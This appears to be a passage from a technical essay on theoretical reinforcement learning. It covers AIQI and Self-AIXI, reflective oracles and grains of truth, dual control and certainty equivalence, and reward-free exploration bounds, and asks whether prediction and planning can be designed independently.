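AIQI can keep exploring at a constant rate because its gap doesn't have to reach zero, unlike the gaps of the burst-exploring agent and Inq. In the example, random actions add at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma) = 0.02$ to the gap.

Keeping the rate $\tau$ constant also simplifies the proof. The look-ahead is fixed at 39 steps, so the chance of following any particular plan for that long never falls below a fixed positive number. As the overall prediction error vanishes, the error on that plan must therefore vanish too. If $\tau$ shrank towards zero or the look-ahead grew, this minimum chance would also shrink, possibly faster than the predictions improved. Kim and Lee extend the theorem only to discount weights that shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence, which keeps the horizon bounded.

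This way of exploring is crude. Suppose a lock opens after three "downs" in a row and AIQI prefers "up". With $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI would take about eight billion steps on average to open the lock by accident. Kim and Lee suggest more directed exploration, such as that of knowledge-seeking agents, as future work. AIQI also takes risks regardless of what it predicts. Even if it expected a trap behind the door, it would open the door within 2,000 steps on average.

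On its own histories, AIQI also becomes $\varepsilon$-optimal in the mixture $\xi$, which is AIXI's standard of optimality. The loss in the mixture is at most the average of the losses in the environments, weighted by their current probabilities. This average becomes small once the losses are small in the environments where the probability remains.

### The grain of truth

The proof assumed that AIQI's mixtures give positive weight to the true return-predictor. This grain-of-truth condition is harder for AIQI to meet than for AIXI. AIXI's hypothesis class only has to contain the environment, but AIQI's returns also depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictions and therefore on its class. The class must therefore contain a correct description of an agent that uses that same class.

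Computable predictors are not enough for AIQI, because its own behaviour may produce returns that none of them describes. This can happen because AIQI chooses actions by averaging over all of them, which no program can do exactly. Adding the missing predictor to the class changes the average, and therefore the behaviour, so the same problem arises for the larger class.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a way to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", including questions about programs that consult the oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below $p$, but may answer at random when the probability equals $p$.

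That freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

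Kim and Lee let AIQI's class include every return-predictor whose probabilities can be estimated by a program with access to a reflective oracle. The mixture over this class can then belong to the class too. If such a program can also estimate the environment, so can AIQI's policy and the returns it produces. The oracle may answer at random when two values are equal, so AIQI has to break ties between equally good actions at random.

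Reflective oracles also supply the class of policies that Self-AIXI was missing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies them to Self-AIXI, both in computable environments and in environments that use the oracle. Its grains of truth are limit computable, so a program can approximate them if it can keep revising its answers.

The oracle also lets the class include environments containing other agents of the same kind. Kim and Lee show that if several AIQI agents meet the grain-of-truth condition with respect to one another, each eventually performs within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could against the others, so the agents' policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

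### Learning from another agent's returns

Given another agent's history, AIXI is self-optimising whenever some policy is, but AIQI sometimes isn't, because the returns it learns from in that history reflect the other agent's mistakes.

Kim and Lee's counterexample uses short episodes that give a reward only at the end. In a two-step version with $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward is 1 for playing action 1 twice, 0 for playing action 1 and then a different action, and 0.2 for starting with any other action. The earlier agent started with a random action, and after starting with action 1 it played action 1 again only 10% of the time.

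In this agent's history, action 1 led to an average reward of 0.1 and every other first action led to 0.2. AIQI therefore prefers the other actions when it takes over. Except when it takes rare random actions, it gets 0.2 per episode when it could get 1. With discounting, its value at the start of an episode is about 0.07, and the optimal value is 0.33.

AIXI knows how the environment works, so it would play action 1 twice regardless of what the earlier agent did. AIQI might correct its predictions once its own actions have produced enough returns, but the self-optimising property concerns its value at the moment it takes over. A long history of misleading returns can delay the correction well beyond AIQI's horizon.

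Catt and colleagues prove a self-optimising theorem for Self-AIXI, which keeps a separate model of the environment. They have to assume that the value Self-AIXI expects from its own predicted behaviour is close to the value of the policies that learn successfully. They haven't found an interesting class where this assumption holds.

### Experiments with small games

Both papers tested approximations of their agents against MC-AIXI-CTW, the practical version of AIXI that uses a context-tree predictor.

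Catt and colleagues changed only how the planner simulates the agent's own later actions. The standard version picks them at random, and their version predicts them with a second context tree. They ran each agent once for 10,000 steps in each of five environments, with 500 simulations per action. Average rewards over the last 2,000 steps were as follows:

| Environment | Random simulated actions | Predicted simulated actions |
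|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues count the last two as ties. The results suggest that a self-model can make planning more efficient, though a single run per environment is weak evidence. Both agents still planned, so the test doesn't show that self-prediction can replace planning.

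Kim and Lee tested an agent without a planner, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on the grid, Kuhn poker and biased rock-paper-scissors, with eight runs each. AIQI-CTW did better in all three for the same amount of computing time. It chose actions so much faster that they ran it for 100,000 steps, against 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. On the grid, they also reduced the number of simulations MC-AIXI-CTW used. With orders of magnitude more computing, MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance in these games.

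The experiments used settings far from those in the theorem. AIQI-CTW used 9 or 13 return levels and set the period equal to the return horizon. It began by acting almost entirely at random, then reduced its exploration rate towards 0.01. The experiments are therefore evidence that predicting returns is efficient, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

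Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about the environment only from its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore still classes it as "decoupled", and proposes agents that use a single mixture over universes. Each universe is a hypothesis that covers both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent can treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world.

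This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as an independent coin flip expects 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it defects. An agent that is 90% sure the other copy will choose as it does expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates.

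The second agent follows evidential decision theory, so it judges an action by what the action indicates as well as by what it causes. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning in the case of twins, because one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends it with Ockham's razor. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior already favors some similarity.

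These agents also need a grain of truth, which reflective oracles again provide. With it, they converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. They can use their joint predictions either for full planning or for one-step choices, as in Self-AIXI.

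Wyeth finds that joint and separate models differ less than one might expect. If both use all the hypotheses that a program with a reflective oracle can express, each model gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent with separate models can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its world are connected, and an agent with a joint model can learn that they aren't. However, a fixed factor that matters little for prediction can still change how an agent acts, as it does with the dogmatic prior.

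## Can prediction and planning be designed independently?

The definition of AIXI suggests a division of labour. One team could build the best possible predictor, another team the best possible planner, and joining the two would give the best possible agent. The argument against working this way has two premises:

- What is worth learning depends on the reward and the horizon. An agent that gives the unknown arm a probability of 0.05 should ignore it if $\gamma = 0.9$ and try it if $\gamma = 0.99$.
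- What an agent learns depends on how it acts. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets no data about the right one.

If so, a designer must know the planner's goals to decide what the predictor has to get right, and must know what the agent will learn from a plan to judge whether the plan is good. By this argument, neither part can be designed or judged alone.

Both premises are true. They allow prediction and planning each to be defined without mentioning the other, but in general they rule out two other kinds of independence. The first is certainty equivalence, where the planner needs only the predictor's current best estimate. The second is that combining a predictor that has a good guarantee with a planner that has one always produces an agent with a good guarantee.

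### Defining the parts separately

When a policy $\pi$ acts in an environment $\nu$, the probability of a history is

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k<t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

When we compare two environments using Bayes' rule, the factors from $\pi$ are the same for both and cancel. The posterior therefore depends on which actions the agent took and what happened next, but not on why it took them. AIXI, a knowledge-seeking agent and an agent that chooses actions by flipping coins would hold the same beliefs if they had the same prior and history.

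The goal is just as easy to replace. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) keeps AIXI's mixture but replaces the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every possible history. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected $u$ under the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter are partly motivated by AI alignment, for which they say we may want a "modular and user-specifiable utility function".

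They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function $u$ is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Discounted rewards meet this condition because late rewards have little weight. Undiscounted rewards can violate it. In their example, the environment gives a reward only the first time the agent takes action 1, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. No policy is optimal, because waiting one more step always gives a larger reward but waiting forever gives nothing.

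The two definitions are connected in one respect, because AIXI's class includes environments that may stop producing percepts, and whoever defines the utility has to decide what that means. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the discount weights are $2^{-t}$. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives.

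- If the end of the percepts means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1.
- Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and assuming the worst. The worst possible reward here is 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

The best action changes even though the predictor and the rewards stay the same. For discounted rewards, the two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, so choosing between them makes no difference to AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1.

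Prediction and planning can be defined separately only for agents that model their environment. AIQI instead predicts its own future returns, which depend on its policy, so any definition of a correct prediction must refer to how the agent will act.

### The separation principle in control theory

Control engineers know of a problem where the two parts separate much further. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controller's input, plus noise:

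$$x_{k+1} = F x_k + G u_k + v_k.$$

The controller doesn't see the state $x_k$ directly, only a linear measurement of it with more noise. All the noise follows a bell curve, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the states and inputs. The best input is then

$$u_k = -L_k\, \mathbb{E}[x_k \mid \text{data so far}],$$

where the gain $L_k$ is exactly what it would be if there were no noise and the controller could see the state. One engineer can therefore compute the gains from the costs and the dynamics, while another builds the estimator without knowing the costs.

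A single step shows why this works. Suppose the estimate of the state is 10 with variance $\sigma^2$, and an input $u$ leads to a cost of $(x+u)^2 + u^2$. The expected cost is

$$(10+u)^2 + u^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is lowest at $u = -5$, whatever the variance. The uncertainty adds a fixed amount that no choice of input can change. Over many steps, a further condition is necessary, which is that today's input must not affect how uncertain the controller will be tomorrow. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem it doesn't, because the controller knows exactly how far each input moves the state and can subtract that from the measurements.

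The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied the opposite case around 1960 and called it dual control. An input has a dual effect if it changes both the state and how accurately the controller can estimate the state later. On this basis, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguish controllers that learn passively from whatever measurements arrive from those that learn actively by taking into account what their inputs will reveal.

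They also stated a theorem for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of sensor. Under this theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the inputs have no dual effect on the variance of the estimate. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found an error in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample to it in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*.

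In the counterexample, the controller starts with an estimate of zero, and its only useful measurement is the sign of the state after the first input. If the first input is zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and learning it removes about 64% of the variance. If the input pushes the expected state three standard deviations above zero, the sign will almost certainly be positive, and learning it removes less than 2%. The input therefore has a dual effect. But the most informative input is zero, which is also what the certainty-equivalent controller chooses, so certainty equivalence is optimal anyway.

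Derpich and Yüksel also show that the "if" half holds under a weaker assumption than the 1974 theorem's. The estimation error need only be the same across some set of policies that includes an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. A sensor that is exact within a range and noisy outside it can meet this condition if a sensible controller always keeps the state within that range.

Learning problems rarely resemble these favourable cases. In a bandit, the agent can get data about an arm only by pulling it, so every pull has a dual effect.

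### Caution and probing

Certainty equivalence can fail even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the state is 10, there is one step left, and the cost is the square of the final state. An input $u$ moves the state by either 0 or $2u$, with equal probability. On average it moves the state by $u$, so the certainty-equivalent controller chooses $u = -10$. The state then ends at 10 or −10, and the cost is 100 either way, the same as doing nothing. Choosing $u = -5$ leaves the state at 10 or 0, for an expected cost of 50. When the effect of an input is uncertain, a larger input makes the final state more uncertain, so a good controller uses smaller inputs than certainty equivalence would choose.

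Uncertainty can also call for a larger input. Suppose the state again starts at 10, and the cost at each of ten steps is the square of the state. An input $u$ moves the state by either $+u$ or $-u$. The sign is fixed but unknown, and the controller assigns equal probability to each. The average effect of any input is zero, so the certainty-equivalent controller does nothing. It therefore never learns the sign and incurs a cost of 100 at every step, for a total of 1,000.

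A controller that probes with $u = 1$ moves the state to 11 or 9. The expected cost of that step is (121 + 81)/2 = 101. The controller learns the sign from the result, so its next input takes the state to zero and it incurs no further costs.

Whether this probe is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Probing gives a total loss of 101 with either one or two steps left, while doing nothing gives 100 with one step left and 200 with two. The best size for the probe depends on the noise. Here a probe of 0.01 would reveal the sign just as well and reduce the total loss to 100.0001, but if random disturbances also moved the state, such a small probe would reveal almost nothing about the sign.

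In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured both effects in a system with two inputs, where the controller doesn't know how strongly an input affects the state. They estimated the expected cost of each first input they tried from 10,000 simulated runs, always following it with the best second input. The table shows three of their seven cases.

| Average believed effect of one unit of input | Certainty-equivalent first input | Best first input found | Cost of certainty equivalence | Lowest cost found |
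|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.30 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| −0.5, with no cost for the state after the first input | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.656 | 0.605 |

In the top row, the best controller is cautious and uses less than half the certainty-equivalent input. In the middle row, certainty equivalence applies no input, as in the example with the unknown sign, and its cost is 37% higher than that of the best first input. In the bottom row, the first input can disturb the state without penalty, and the best input is larger than the certainty-equivalent one. Across all seven cases, the cost of certainty equivalence is between 5% and 37% higher than that of the best input found.

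A planner should account for future learning, but this is hard to do, and none of the more sophisticated methods in the comparison was consistently the best. In the middle row, three of the four alternatives to certainty equivalence also gave a first input of zero. The fourth, Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, gave 2.40 and had a cost of 18.70, but it did worse than certainty equivalence in the bottom row.

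A modular design is still possible even though certainty equivalence fails. AIXI's planner needs the whole posterior and the rule for updating it, but it can use the predictor as a black box that takes any hypothetical history and returns probabilities. The predictor's designers don't have to know the planner's goal.

### Why good parts can make a bad agent

Combining a good predictor with an optimal planner does not guarantee an asymptotically optimal agent. Solomonoff's predictor makes few mistakes, and AIXI's planner finds the best policy for whatever mixture it has, but Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

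The choice of universal machine shows the difference most clearly. Changing the machine raises the bound on the predictor's mistakes by only a constant, but it can ruin the agent, as the dogmatic prior does. Leike and Hutter argue that this happens because a discounting agent has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough to correct its prior's biases.

The harm a prior does also depends on the planner. In the prediction task, the dogmatic prior ruins an AIXI that plans ahead but not one with a horizon of one step, so judging whether this prior is good enough requires knowing the agent's horizon.

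The guarantees do add up if the predictor's guarantee covers actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose the mixture's value for every policy is within $\delta$ of the true value, and let $\pi$ be the best policy according to the mixture. Then

$$V^*_\mu \leq V^*_\xi + \delta = V^\pi_\xi + \delta \leq V^\pi_\mu + 2\delta.$$

If no policy's forecast is off by more than 0.01, the plan is within 0.02 of the optimum, and the proof assumes nothing else about the predictor or the planner. AIXI has no such guarantee because its predictions only have to become accurate for the policy it follows. It remains to ask whether an agent can learn to predict accurately for every policy without knowing how it will use the predictions.

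### Exploring before there is a reward

Prediction and planning can be designed independently in some environments. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in episodes of $H$ steps. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any rewards. It must then stop exploring and is given a reward function, which may be designed to expose gaps in its data. Using only those data, it must find a policy whose expected total reward per episode is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The same data must suffice for any number of reward functions.

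Their algorithm has four stages:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it makes up a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It then runs an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm to learn how to get there.
2. It follows the resulting policies at random and records what happens.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from these records.
4. When it receives a real reward function, it gives the estimated transitions and the rewards to any standard planner.

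Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn much about them. The algorithm can ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$. With 100 states, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is five in a million. Even if they all led to the highest possible reward, these states would add at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected total, because there are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step and each is worth at most $H$. Every other state-action pair appears in the data at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as it would under the policy that reaches it most often.

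The number of episodes required is on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. If the agent knows the reward function from the start, $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. Exploring without knowing the reward function therefore takes about $S$ times as much data, or 100 times as much with 100 states.

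The extra factor of $S$ comes from having to estimate a whole distribution instead of one average. If the reward is known, the agent mostly needs the average value of the states each action leads to, and estimating one such average to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. If the reward could be anything, the agent needs the probabilities of all $S$ possible next states, and estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy takes about $S/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

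Later work reduced the dependence on $H$. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate reward-seeking runs and explores to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. The best algorithms now need about $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The extra factor of $S$ is therefore unavoidable when the agent explores without knowing the goal.

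The cost disappears if the possible goals are limited. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward comes from a fixed list whose length is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. The agent doesn't use the list while it explores. The leading terms are as follows:

| What the agent has to be ready for | Episodes needed, for small $\varepsilon$ |
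|---|---|
| One reward function, known from the start | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function on a fixed list of polynomial length | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function at all | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |

According to Ridel and Cohen, the 2023 bound has a second term of order $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, this term exceeds the leading term until $\varepsilon$ falls below about $10^{-11}$. Their own algorithm reduces the second term to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, so in the same example the leading term is the larger one once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.001.

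In a linear Markov decision process, $d$ known features of each state and action determine the rewards and transitions, so the agent can learn about states it has never visited. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that exploring such a process without a reward takes about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Even with a known reward, the worst case takes at least $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, so apart from the powers of $H$, knowing the reward gives no advantage. This is consistent with the earlier results, because both bounds describe the worst process with $d$ features, and a process with a plain table of states has more structure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward-free exploration to a more flexible family of models.

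### What reward-free exploration does and does not separate

Jin and colleagues describe their method as "decoupling exploration and planning", and it is the best evidence that the argument against independence is too broad. An agent can learn enough to plan well for a goal it did not know about while exploring. In these settings, not knowing the reward in advance increases the number of samples needed by only a factor of $S$, and sometimes not at all.

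But learning to predict still depends on acting in this method, because the agent has to plan how to reach every state, using made-up rewards in place of real ones. The designer must also choose the horizon and the accuracy before exploration begins, because they determine which states the agent can ignore and how much data it needs. An agent that explored for ten-step episodes may not have learned enough to plan for a hundred steps.

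The bounds also count only episodes. They leave out the reward the agent misses while exploring, and the environment resets at the start of each episode. If an agent with only one life faced the door that leads to either a treasure or a trap, it would have to go through the door to be ready for every goal.

### When the model cannot be right about everything

The discussion so far has assumed that a model can be as detailed as the data allow. A practical agent's model is limited, so it must be inaccurate somewhere, and where its errors occur may matter more than their average size.

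A robot in a warehouse could plan with either of two models. The first is wrong only in predicting that a weak bridge will hold. The second correctly predicts that the bridge won't hold but gets the colour of half the walls wrong. The second model is much worse at predicting camera images, yet a robot that plans with it stays safe, while a robot that plans with the first may drive onto the bridge.

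Designers usually train a model to predict the next observation but use it to earn reward. Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in 2020. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)*, they found that the correlation between a model's predictive fit and the reward earned using it could be as low as 0.07 in a simulated running task. They could also alter a model so that it fitted the data equally well but earned half the reward.

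Small errors can also grow when the planner feeds a model's predictions back into the model. If each simulated step enlarges an existing error by 10%, an initial error is about 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. A model that predicts single steps well may therefore predict the outcomes of long plans poorly.

Recent work on quite different systems describes the same mismatch. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility (2026)* concerns simulated people used to train robots. Existing tests mostly measure how closely these simulations resemble real human behaviour, rather than how much they help the robot learn. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making? (2026)* similarly criticises judging learned simulators by the visual quality of their videos. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection (2026)* studies a control task where the reward depends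 partly on hidden variables in the simulator, so it can't be determined from the current observation and action alone. A model could describe everything the agent currently sees and still omit information the planner needs.

One response is to train the model for its use. Value-aware learning penalises a prediction error according to how much it changes the estimated value. Taken to its limit, this leads to value equivalence, which only requires the model $\hat P$ to give the right expected value for the next state:

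$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and their values are 0 and 1. A model predicts that the action always leads to state Z, which has value 0.5. This prediction is wrong every time, and Bayes' rule would give the model a weight of zero after one observation. But the model gives the action the correct value of 0.5, so the error does not affect planning. If the goal changes so that Z is worth 0.9 while X and Y keep their values, the same model overestimates the action's value by 0.4, while an accurate model would still give the correct value.

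*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning (2026)* reviews several related methods that adapt the model to the policy's current direction of improvement or to a particular goal. Its own approach is more modest. The model still only predicts, but its training rewards accuracy over several steps instead of one, because the planner will use it to predict several steps ahead. The predictor's designer must therefore know the approximate planning horizon, but not the planner's goal.

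*Optimistic World Models (2026)* connects prediction and planning much more closely. It adds a bonus to the usual measure of fit, so that training favours models in which the agent could earn more reward. In the two-lever example, the bonus breaks the tie between a good right lever and a bad one, so the agent tries the right lever. For Markov decision processes with a small table of states, the method provably converges to an optimal policy if the weight of the bonus, $\alpha(t)$, goes to zero while $t\,\alpha(t)$ grows without limit. The first condition lets evidence eventually outweigh the bonus, and the second keeps the bonus large enough to break ties. For example, $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$ meets both conditions.

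Here a certainty-equivalent planner explores only because its predictor is deliberately distorted. This is evidence that designing the two together can help, but it doesn't show that doing so is necessary, since one could leave the predictor undistorted and build the optimism into the planner.

### One goal or many

Keeping prediction and planning separate helps most clearly when an agent must pursue many goals in the same environment. Suppose a designer has $N$ goals that weren't specified before exploration. Exploring afresh for each goal takes about $N \times H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while a single reward-free exploration takes about $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 states, separation needs less data once there are more than about 100 goals. If the goals come from a fixed list and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, separation needs less data from the second goal on. Jin and colleagues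 point out that designers often change a reward function repeatedly until the agent behaves as they want, so even a project with one final goal may use many reward functions.

A changing environment is another reason not to fit a model too closely to one task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change (2025)* argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, because the model can specialise in the situations its policy leads to. After a sudden change, a specialised model may be wrong about all the new situations the agent meets.

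The case for designing prediction and planning together is strongest for an agent with one goal, one life and limited resources. Such an agent gives up reward whenever it experiments, and it has no use for most of what a neutral explorer would learn. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* argues that a model that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model of limited size can't be accurate everywhere.

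Neither case requires complete separation or complete integration. The reward-free results suggest that the two teams can work separately once they have agreed on a horizon, an accuracy and a rough range of possible goals. This is much less coordination than the argument against independence seems to require, but more than AIXI's definition provides for.

The agreement is useful only if the agent can feasibly learn about everything within that range. This is feasible in a simulator with 100 states that restarts after every episode. In AIXI's class of environments, the next percept may depend on the entire history, so each history is in effect a new state. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, and the number of episodes in the reward-free bound grows with the square of the number of states.
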